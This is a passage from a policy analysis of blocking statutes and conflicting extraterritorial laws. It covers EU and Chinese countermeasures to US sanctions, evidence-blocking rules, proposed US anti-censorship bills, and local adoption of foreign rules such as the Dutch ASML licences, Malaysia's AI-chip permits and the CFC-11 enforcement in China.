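These rulings are awkward to reconcile, because a firm doesn't have to give a reason when it cancels but should have one on record in case the customer sues. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the Court, had proposed requiring firms to give their reasons, though he also complained that the statute put them in an impossible and unfair position.

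The Commission sometimes grants permission. Clearstream, which holds securities for investors in Germany, froze dividends belonging to an Iranian-owned company, IFIC, after the United States sanctioned IFIC in 2018. The Commission authorised this in 2020. IFIC challenged the decision, partly because it had not had a hearing, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in 2023. The exemption let Clearstream avoid penalties from both the United States and the EU, but IFIC lost protection that the statute might have given it.

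### Why firms still left Iran

The statute forbids firms from obeying the American sanctions, but it does not require anyone to trade with Iran. The Commission confirmed in its 2018 guidance that companies remained free to enter, stay in or leave Iran on business grounds. A company that had lost its bank loans because of the sanctions could cite that loss as a business ground for leaving.

The penalty for obeying American sanctions was also far smaller than the penalty for breaking them. BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion for violations, while a German firm that complied risked a fine of at most €500,000. If the firm in the worked example faced a 30 per cent chance of a fine that size, the expected penalty would be €150,000, too small to change its decision.

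Governments seldom tried to impose even these fines. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against BAWAG, a bank that had closed the accounts of about a hundred Cubans because an American investment firm was buying it. The proceedings led BAWAG to reopen the accounts, but only because the United States gave it permission to keep the customers. Austria then dropped the case.

Private lawsuits could not solve this problem. Bank Melli had a contract to enforce, but an exporter usually has none when a bank declines to open an account for it. A European court also could not protect the American financing that Total had feared losing.

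### China's blocking rules

The Chinese government has built its own system in stages. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) gives the first stage as the Unreliable Entity List of 2020, which the Ministry of Commerce can use against foreign companies that stop doing business with Chinese ones.

In January 2021 China's Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules that resemble the EU's blocking statute. They cover foreign measures that stop Chinese people and companies from trading normally with third countries, as secondary sanctions do. The ministry can issue an order forbidding compliance with such a measure, and a Chinese company can apply for an exemption from the order.

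In June 2021, China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures aimed directly at Chinese citizens and organisations. An injured Chinese party can sue anyone who does. The government added detailed regulations in March 2025.

Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 835 on 7 April 2026, and the government published it on 13 April. It covers what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) argues that the decree mostly organises and extends existing tools. But as a decree of the State Council, China's cabinet, it outranks the commerce ministry's rules.

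China's Ministry of Justice takes the lead in deciding whether a foreign measure is improper. According to Reed Smith, officials must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations, and any other relevant factor. International lawyers already ask a similar question about connection when they assess extraterritorial rules. The last factor is broad enough to let officials reach almost any conclusion.

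In the decree, China also claims a right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. It therefore objects to other states' rules when those states have only a weak connection to the conduct they regulate, and the Chinese government will decide for itself whether another state's connection, or its own, is strong enough.

Once officials identify a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or assist with it. The decree provides several means of enforcement:

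- **Prohibition orders.** The Ministry of Justice can order a particular person or company, Chinese or foreign, to stop complying. Anyone who disobeys may face fines, exclusion from government contracts, and limits on trade, data transfers or travel.
- **The Malicious Entity List.** Officials can list foreigners who promote or take part in the measure, then freeze their assets in China, refuse them visas or forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. The penalties can extend to other companies that a listed party controls.
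- **Private lawsuits.** An injured Chinese citizen or organisation can ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award compensation.

Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that the word "promote" could cover people who only lobby for a foreign measure. Besides sanctions, the decree can apply to foreign rules on corruption, competition and data protection, unless another Chinese law already governs the subject.

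A European company can look up the blocked laws in an annex. A company in China may have less warning, because the ban applies once officials decide that a measure is improper, a decision they "may" announce. Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for a waiver. As Debevoise notes, that includes a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary but not the parent.

### The order for five refineries

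China first formally used its blocking power on 2 May 2026, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. The Ministry of Commerce issued the order under the 2021 rules, not the new decree. The order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions imposed on five companies for allegedly dealing in Iranian oil. The companies include Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian.

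Independent refineries had little American business to lose, so the order matters more to their banks, insurers and suppliers. A Chinese bank now violates the order if it drops one of the five refineries to protect its dollar account, but risks secondary sanctions if it keeps the refinery as a customer. In 2024, Chinese banks delayed Russian payments after a similar American threat, but no Chinese order prohibited this at the time.

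How much this changes will depend on whether Beijing punishes a Chinese bank. Debevoise observed in April that China had used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely. Gibson Dunn was unsure how much the April decrees would change enforcement, but had little doubt that Beijing was sending a warning.

### A cargo of cameras

Private lawsuits have gone further. In June 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a Shanghai Maritime Court judgment about surveillance equipment that was never delivered to its buyers. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) sets out the facts.

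In October 2022 the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, hired the Singapore arm of the shipping line Ocean Network Express to carry Hikvision products to Panama. Hikvision was on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist, but the subsidiary was not. The contract provided for Singapore law and the Singapore courts, and allowed the carrier to return the cargo if it faced risks or adverse consequences.

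When the goods arrived, the carrier asked who would use them and where. The subsidiary said that some were going on to Venezuela and Nicaragua but refused to say more. The carrier classed the shipment as high-risk under its compliance programme and sent the cargo back to Shanghai in June 2023. The subsidiary refused to take the cargo and sued for its full value.

The court awarded the full value plus interest. It held that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law overrides a contract's choice of foreign law, and that compliance with American export controls does not excuse a breach. The blacklisted parent was neither a party to the contract nor a plaintiff, but this didn't matter because the carrier had acted in response to restrictions on the parent.

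The carrier may have done more than American law required. The Entity List restricts the supply of American items to Hikvision and does not in itself forbid carrying Hikvision's cameras to Panama. But the two final destinations also raised questions, which the customer had refused to answer. A careful carrier might have returned similar cargo from any manufacturer. The court's approach leaves little room for a refusal with mixed motives.

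Awarding damages instead of a fine may also make Chinese judgments easier to enforce abroad, because the penal judgment rule doesn't obviously cover a judgment that compensates a private company. A Singapore court could still object that the parties had chosen Singapore law, but that would do little to protect a shipping line that has a Shanghai office and whose ships call at Chinese ports.

An arbitration clause also may not keep such disputes out of Chinese courts. According to Morrison Foerster, in a November 2024 case the Nanjing Maritime Court took jurisdiction under the same law although the contract called for arbitration in Singapore.

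### Laws that block evidence

Without a company's documents, a regulator may be unable to prove a violation. Governments can ask each other for evidence under mutual legal assistance treaties, but this can take many months, so courts and regulators often demand documents directly from the company. Several states forbid companies to comply with these demands.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, a foreign court order or official decision demanding personal data has no legal effect in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company can still transfer data on other lawful grounds, and may, for instance, be able to send data it needs to defend itself in a lawsuit. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a large company risks a much heavier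 penalty under this article than under the Blocking Statute.

Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval, whether or not the data are personal. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and in serious cases the authorities can also close the business.

American law, by contrast, can compel companies to disclose data held abroad. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeal court ruled for the company in 2016 because the statute behind the warrant did not cover data held abroad. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored.

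Suppose American investigators serve a warrant on a cloud company for a German customer's emails, stored in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act requires the company to produce them, but sending them breaches the GDPR unless there is a suitable agreement or another lawful ground. The Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has made an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain was the first to do so and Australia the second. A provider that would break Chinese law by complying has to rely on the judge's general willingness to respect foreign interests.

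Judges have been reluctant to let companies withhold evidence, even when foreign law forbids them to supply it. In 1987, in a case about a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that a French ban on supplying evidence did not stop American courts from ordering it. It said courts should weigh the importance of the documents, other ways to get the information, and the interests of both states. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks that had refused to give records to US investigators looking into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks had argued that Chinese law required the investigators to request the records through a treaty.

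A company has a better chance of persuading such a judge if it can show that its own government really would punish it. The French ban dates from 1968, and in its best-known conviction, in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000. American judges have understandably treated the ban as a weak excuse. A state that wants foreign courts to respect its blocking law therefore has a reason to punish a firm to show that the law is enforced.

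China has now used Decree 835 to restrict evidence-gathering for foreign investigations. The US government says that in May and August 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Justice barred people from assisting two EU investigations, one involving Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the other involving the online retailer JD.com (China Money Network, *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns*, 2026). Both investigations concern foreign subsidies that may distort competition in the EU.

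Nuctech had already tried this argument without an official order. In 2024 its Polish and Dutch subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend a demand for emails on servers in China, saying that Chinese law forbade them to comply, and the court's president refused. A prohibition from the ministry makes the conflict harder to dismiss. But it may not help Nuctech much, because when a company does not cooperate, the European Commission can decide a subsidy case on the evidence it has, which could leave out documents in the company's favour.

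### The American warning and China's reply

On 30 November 2026 three US agencies published a joint advisory about Decree 835 and five other Chinese decrees. "All U.S. companies with business-related interests in China should be concerned," they wrote (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). They warned that companies, their staff and employees' families could face prosecution, lawsuits, seizures and travel bans. They added that American companies "should not have to choose" between obeying US law and protecting their people and investments from retaliation (China Money Network, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks*).

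China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports the ministry's position that the decrees are defensive, follow international practice and target no particular country, and that law-abiding companies have nothing to worry about. The ministry blamed American export controls and sanctions for the risks that companies face, and cited a survey in which 95 per cent of American companies called their Chinese operations important to their competitiveness and 92 per cent said they were profitable.

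The survey doesn't refute the warning, because a profitable company can still be in legal danger and has more for the authorities to seize. The assurance to law-abiding companies doesn't refute it either, because an American manufacturer may be able to obey Chinese law only by breaking American law. But the United States has imposed the choice that the American agencies were objecting to on foreign banks for decades. By the agencies' reasoning, Turkish banks should not have had to choose between lawful Russian customers and their dollar accounts either.

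The two governments also disagree about what the decrees mean. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) points out that Decree 834, on supply chains, encourages companies to diversify their suppliers, yet the advisory treats diversification as something China could punish. Both readings are possible. Debevoise thinks the decree is plainly meant to cover a foreign company that refuses wool from Xinjiang, but finds it unclear whether an ordinary move to suppliers elsewhere would lead to an investigation.

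### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

In late summer 2026, two Republican members of the US House introduced bills that would protect speech covered by the First Amendment from foreign online-safety laws. Michael Rulli introduced the GRANITE Act, and Warren Davidson introduced the HOMEFRONT Act.

| | GRANITE | HOMEFRONT |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 27 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| American courts | May not enforce foreign censorship orders | The same, unless the First Amendment would not protect the conduct |
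| American officials | No express rule | May not help to investigate or enforce |
| Extradition | No express rule | Barred |
| Lawsuits against foreign regulators | A declaration that the order is unenforceable | A declaration, an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 in damages |

Neither bill would forbid an American company to obey Ofcom or penalize it for doing so. For a firm, that is the most important difference from the European and Chinese laws. The bills' enforcement provisions would mostly write into statute what American judges already tend to do. The bills would make a larger change to the immunity that protected Ofcom when 4chan sued it.

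Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, helped devise the model for both bills. In *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (2026), he accepts that global companies with staff, bank accounts or data centres abroad would remain exposed and would have to consider pulling out of those countries, so the bill would help least where foreign regulators have most power. He also expects the bill's definition of expression to include the development of AI models, so the bill could apply to some foreign AI rules.

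His analysis of Davidson's bill, *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act (Davidson's GRANITE)* (2026), notes that HOMEFRONT defines the orders it covers as those of a foreign court, but Ofcom is a regulator that issues fines without going to court. Unless Congress amends that definition, the bill might not cover Ofcom, the agency that inspired it.

Supporters disagree about damages. The R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) favors a declaration without damages, arguing that cash awards encourage people to file suits for their own sake. Byrne wants awards large enough to deter regulators from sending demands at all, and a Wyoming bill he co-wrote set a minimum of $1 million. The SPEECH Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 2010, is a precedent for the more cautious approach. It stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel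 judgments that fail First Amendment standards.

GRANITE was still a proposal when Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, made the case for it on 18 November. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but to a House with fewer Republicans. Jim Jordan, who has led the House campaign against foreign digital regulators, will head the smaller group, according to Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*

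### How firms respond

A company subject to two conflicting laws can try to divide itself so that no single part has to obey both. A local unit with its own staff, computers and bank handles the business that the foreign state forbids, as when China National Petroleum Corporation let its small Bank of Kunlun handle Iranian payments. Data can stay on local servers that head office cannot access, which makes it easier to argue that the parent does not control the data. In the worked example, the firm would pay up to $21 million for a split that let it make the sale without incurring either penalty.

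But governments can apply their rules to a company because of who owns or controls it. American sanctions on Iran bind foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control, and Chinese officials can extend a Malicious Entity listing to companies under the listed party's control. To satisfy both governments, a parent may have to separate from the business so completely that it has in effect sold it.

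Some firms ask for an exemption. Clearstream got one from the authority that enforces the blocking law, and BAWAG got one from the United States. But a firm that applies tells the authorities exactly what it wants to do, so if they refuse, it can hardly claim later that it acted for some other reason.

The easiest response is often to give a different reason for a refusal, or none. Debevoise advises companies in China to revise termination clauses that explicitly mention foreign sanctions, and to avoid announcing a change of supplier in words that could sound like discrimination against China. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* suggests contracts that put the burden of the conflict on the other party. This is sensible legal advice, but it favours firms with good lawyers, and outsiders often can't tell whether a firm left for business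 reasons or because of a foreign rule. Telekom, by contrast, sent notices to several customers with Iranian links within days of the sanctions, which made its reason fairly clear.

A firm's last option is to leave the market or not enter it. A firm that fears a blocking law will force it to keep a customer after sanctions begin may turn away customers who seem likely to be sanctioned. Blocking laws can then hurt the local companies they are supposed to help, and the harm won't reach a court because those companies have no contract to sue on.

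### Sovereignty and the firms in between

Defenders of blocking laws argue that a state which lets its companies obey foreign sanctions has allowed a foreign legislature to set its trade policy. French companies, for example, left Iran although France never decided that they should. A ban on compliance at least makes companies consider local law when they decide whether to obey foreign sanctions, and it gives them a reason for refusing that they can show to a foreign court or official.

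Such a law can also be useful in negotiations. In the late 1990s the EU combined its new statute with a complaint to the World Trade Organization over the American law on Cuba. The two sides reached an understanding, and until 2019 successive presidents suspended the part of the law that let Americans sue foreign companies over confiscated Cuban property. The trade complaint was probably responsible for much of this result, so the case is only modest evidence that the statute helped, but the outcome was better than anything the statute achieved over Iran.

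Critics answer that the penalty falls on the wrong party. Telekom did not write the American sanctions and could not repeal them. Ocean Network Express, a Singaporean carrier, was in a worse position because China punished it for its caution about American rules, and its managers had no vote in either country. A government's objection to foreign pressure on its companies is weaker when it puts the same pressure on another country's companies.

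The criticism applies to these laws' ban on compliance, not to all their provisions. A state can refuse to enforce foreign judgments, or let its companies sue for their losses, without forcing anybody to choose between two penalties. The ban is also easier to defend when the foreign rule did not require a company to refuse the customer. A European bank that closes a sanctioned judge's account out of excessive caution may be able to reopen it and still obey American law. Punishing such overcompliance would protect local customers without forcing the bank to break either law.

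Where the laws really do conflict, a fair blocking law would excuse firms that face ruin abroad or compensate them for the losses it causes. The EU's exemption and the balancing test in *Bank Melli* partly meet this standard. China's waiver might too, but a foreign carrier in Ocean Network Express's position could not apply for one.

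## When the local state adopts the rule

Instead of passing a blocking law against a foreign rule, a state can write the rule into its own law. Local adoption means that the local state both enacts and enforces the rule. Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, require this. Governments have also adopted foreign rules to please an ally, keep a supply of goods, get off a blacklist, or get money, or because the rule suited them anyway.

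### Local police and local courts

In the worked example, a foreign fine alone did not deter a sale worth $10 million. If the local state enacts the same prohibition and fine and enforces them at the usual domestic rates, detecting 40 per cent of violations and collecting 90 per cent of fines, the expected fine returns to $18 million. The firm then obeys without any threat to shut it out of a market.

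Detection and collection both have to improve. If local courts collected the fine but relied on foreign detection, the expected fine would be $4.5 million. If local police detected the violation but a foreign authority had to try to collect, it would be $4 million. The firm would still make the sale in either case. With local courts collecting at the usual rate, the police have to catch at least 22 per cent of violations before the firm complies.

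Adoption also removes most of the legal obstacles to enforcement. The conduct is now a crime in both states, so the dual criminality requirement no longer blocks extradition. The local treasury collects the fine, so the penal judgment rule doesn't apply. Prosecutors also no longer need to prove that a trader lied, because openly sending used servers to a laboratory in Shenzhen without a permit now breaks local law.

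A warehouse worker who reports a violator is helping her own police, and managers who refuse a prohibited sale can tell customers that they are obeying local law. The local government can also choose how quickly to tighten the rule, which matters if gradual tightening works better than a sudden ban. Passing a law does not guarantee these benefits, because a government can adopt a rule on paper and leave it unenforced, which is called mock compliance.

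### Dutch licences for ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It needed a Dutch licence to send one to China, and after American lobbying the Dutch government let a licence lapse in 2019. In September 2023 the government began requiring licences for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines too, using a clause of EU law that lets member states add export controls for public security. These machines use an older technology but can still make fairly advanced chips.

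A year later the Dutch added two older ASML models, which the United States had already restricted because they contained American parts. ASML then applied for those export licences in The Hague. Dutch ministers presented the controls as a decision about Dutch security, and they may have meant it, but they also knew that the United States could impose its own controls if they refused. It is hard to tell how much they acted out of friendship with the United States and how much because it controlled parts that ASML needed.

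The rule needs little policing because it binds one manufacturer, ASML, whose machines cost tens of millions of euros or more and depend on its engineers for installation and repairs. ASML says it has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The lack of well-known prosecutions over these licences therefore doesn't show that the state is neglecting enforcement.

The slow timetable gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on machines they could still buy. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024. Some of that increase was ordinary demand for older equipment.

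### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia had no such rule when American investigators began asking about Nvidia servers. In March 2025 its trade minister said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025) reports that the same month his ministry found no breach of the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's export-control law, in the shipments at the centre of Singapore's fraud case. In June the ministry explained that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled items under the act, as The Vibes' *Zero tolerance* (2025) records.

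On 14 July 2025, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and have to give 30 days' notice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The announcement followed reports that Washington planned to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

The directive's text is narrower than the announcement. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners points out that exporters, on a plain reading, have to give notice only if they know or suspect that the chips may help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A trader selling to a Chinese internet company could argue that he suspected nothing of the kind. In its notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), Malaysia also justifies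 the measure partly by citing a UN resolution on such weapons.

In other respects the directive follows American law closely. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that Malaysia took its chip categories largely from the US regulations, and that permit applications must include a re-export licence from the country of origin. Malaysian customs officers and courts enforce the directive, but the United States still decides most cases, because a Malaysian official cannot readily approve an American chip that Washington has refused to release.

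Customs officers have used the rule at least once. On 5 June 2026 they seized 72 servers in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers had been declared as "computer components" and were bound for another Asian country. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reported that officers had detained one suspect. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* put the value at $12.9 million. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the seizure covered 576 chips, far fewer than the roughly 50,000 Megaspeed processors that were unaccounted for.

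A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, or about $4.9 million at the exchange rate implied by reports of the seizure. At the detection and collection rates in the worked example, the expected fine is less than $1.8 million, far too little to deter a company that stands to gain $10 million. Losing the servers costs much more, and an individual can go to prison for ten years, so the deterrent in Malaysia comes mainly from seizure and prison.

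The government's attitude to larger cases has been less settled. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign authority had asked (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether the company's chips had left the country. It added that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral controls but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls" (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026).

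Gaps in Malaysian law make such checks difficult. Importers need no permit, and data centres don't have to reveal their customers. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so a stricter law would be expensive.

The permit rule did not prevent American restrictions on Malaysia. On 16 November the United States listed it among five countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Malaysia then said it would tell all 117 approved data-centre projects to follow the American rules once Washington had set them out officially (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It later ordered the projects not to deal with Megaspeed or six affiliates that Washington had blacklisted. Johari also asked the United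 States for a list of companies importing the chips, and told parliament that his officials could not enforce the rules without one (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

His request is reasonable, but it shows how little Malaysia had done to collect the information itself. A government that wanted to know who was importing the chips could require importers to register.

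Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips for their own market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Malaysia has cooperated because it fears losing access to chips, but only up to the point where it would lose its other big partner, China.

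### China's restrictions on Nvidia chips

China has restricted imports of Nvidia chips for reasons of its own. In the summer of 2025, officials discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work, soon after Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume selling it to them (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). In September, the internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits (Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025)). Inspectors then went to the main ports, where, according to Tom's Hardware, they looked first for these two products and later for smuggled American chips of all kinds.

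Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was trying to create a captive market big enough to absorb the output of Huawei, the main domestic supplier, while letting companies buy what they still needed from Nvidia (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Later events fit this account. In January 2026 customs authorities told their agents that Nvidia's H200 chip could not enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Later that month the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s, with conditions (The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*). TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reported that the first 20,000 reached ByteDance and Tencent only that summer.

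China has not strictly adopted the American rule, since it discouraged the purchase of chips that Washington was willing to sell. But the two policies overlap when a Chinese port inspector stops a crate of smuggled servers. In such cases, the United States gets local enforcement that it could not have obtained by asking.

These restrictions clearly affected legal sales. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) put the first shipments at less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. After Beijing relented, sales of licensed chips reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, before Nvidia stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The effect on smuggling is much less clear. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes were buying restricted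 chips in the same months as the port inspections. An enforcing state that benefits from the local state's self-interest also cannot control when that self-interest ends.

### The Task Force's lists

More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Teams from other countries review each government. Governments with serious gaps go on a "grey list" for increased monitoring, and the worst go on a blacklist, which has long included Iran and North Korea.

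Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but banks and investors treat it as a warning. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that a listed country's capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries became significantly more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing.

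Pakistan shows that grey-listing can lead to prosecutions as well as new laws. Its courts had repeatedly released Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group blamed for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. The Task Force grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018. In February 2020, days before a Task Force meeting, a Pakistani court sent Saeed to prison for financing terrorism. The timing suggests that the government had the Task Force's assessors in mind. Courts later gave him further long sentences, and he stayed in prison after Pakistan left the list in October 2022, which is some evidence that the prosecution was not only meant to satisfy the assessors.

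Across all countries, laws have improved much faster than enforcement. The Task Force's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) rated 76 per cent of countries satisfactory on their laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012. About half had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were effective at doing so.

### Payment, and the return of CFC-11

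The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and bars them from trading in those chemicals with states outside the treaty. Despite the trade ban, China and India refused to join until the rich members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay developing countries for the extra cost of switching. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty. The fund granted China $150 million to close its factories for CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. It granted about $54 million more to help China's manufacturers of insulating foam replace CFC-11. China ended legal production in 2007, and every country had to stop making CFCs by 2010, except for a few uses.

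Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Its concentration should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate, but Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that someone was emitting an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

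Stations on the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, regularly receive air from eastern China. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues combined the stations' readings with wind models to locate the source of the CFC-11. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. For *Blowing It* (2018), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

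The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 and reported finding only a small amount of illegal production and use. It later closed factories and tightened supervision of the raw materials. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang fined a foam company 700,000 yuan and sent its head to prison for ten months.

Two papers from 2021 measured the decline in CFC-11 emissions that followed. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, by Park and colleagues, used measurements from the island stations, and *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, by Montzka and colleagues, used measurements from the remote sites.

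| Emissions, tonnes a year | 2008–12 | At the higher level | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7,200 | About 15,000 (2014–17) | 5,000 |
| World | Similar to 2019 | About 70,000 (2018) | 52,000 |

The fall in eastern China was about 10,000 tonnes, a little over half of the global fall of 18,000. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, and nobody has located all of the rest of the fall, because few stations are placed to detect emissions from other regions.

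The crackdown may also have caused less of the decline than its timing suggests. Emissions of two related chemicals fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, so Park and colleagues concluded that production was already dropping in 2017 and 2018. Some factories may have stopped before the first paper appeared in May 2018, perhaps because China was inspecting polluters of all kinds in those years. But emissions quickly returned to their old level, as measured in air samples that Chinese officials did not collect. The fund had paid to close old plants, but its grants could not stop other people from opening new ones.

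### Sanctions on North Korea

China and Russia voted for the UN sanctions on North Korea. Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council unanimously banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

China enforced some of this, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by 88 per cent in 2018. But customs records omit smuggling. A UN panel of experts later estimated that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019, with much of it transferred at sea to Chinese barges. North Korean workers stayed in both countries after the deadline.

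Russia stopped cooperating once it needed North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts, and China abstained. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite pictures of tankers that Russia supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of oil over the following months, at least twice the annual limit. Eleven countries set up a monitoring team to replace the panel, but it has no UN mandate.

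The comparison is useful because China took part in both cases. Its officials inspected a thousand foam companies, so they could presumably have monitored a few coal ports. A lack of administrative capacity is unlikely to explain the difference.

The Chinese government had little to gain from illegal CFC-11. The makers were small private companies evading Chinese law, legal substitutes existed, and the emissions embarrassed China because it had accepted money to end them. It had more at stake in the sanctions on North Korea, whose collapse could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to the border. Although China voted for the sanctions, it still wanted them strong enough to discourage nuclear tests but too weak to bring down the regime, and its uneven enforcement fits that aim.

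Monitoring also differed, since China could not stop its air from reaching Jeju, whereas the UN panel depended on the consent of the states it criticised. This probably mattered less than the difference in interests. While the panel existed, it documented the coal trade in detail, and observers can still count tankers by satellite, yet the trade went on. Good evidence helps when a government is embarrassed by a violation and has no strong reason to protect it.

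### Recognising mock compliance

In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied how East Asian governments adopted Western financial standards after the 1997 crisis. He found that mock compliance was most likely when openly rejecting a standard would badly hurt the government, real compliance would badly hurt powerful local companies, and outsiders could not easily tell real compliance from mock compliance. All three conditions hold to some degree for AI chips in Malaysia.

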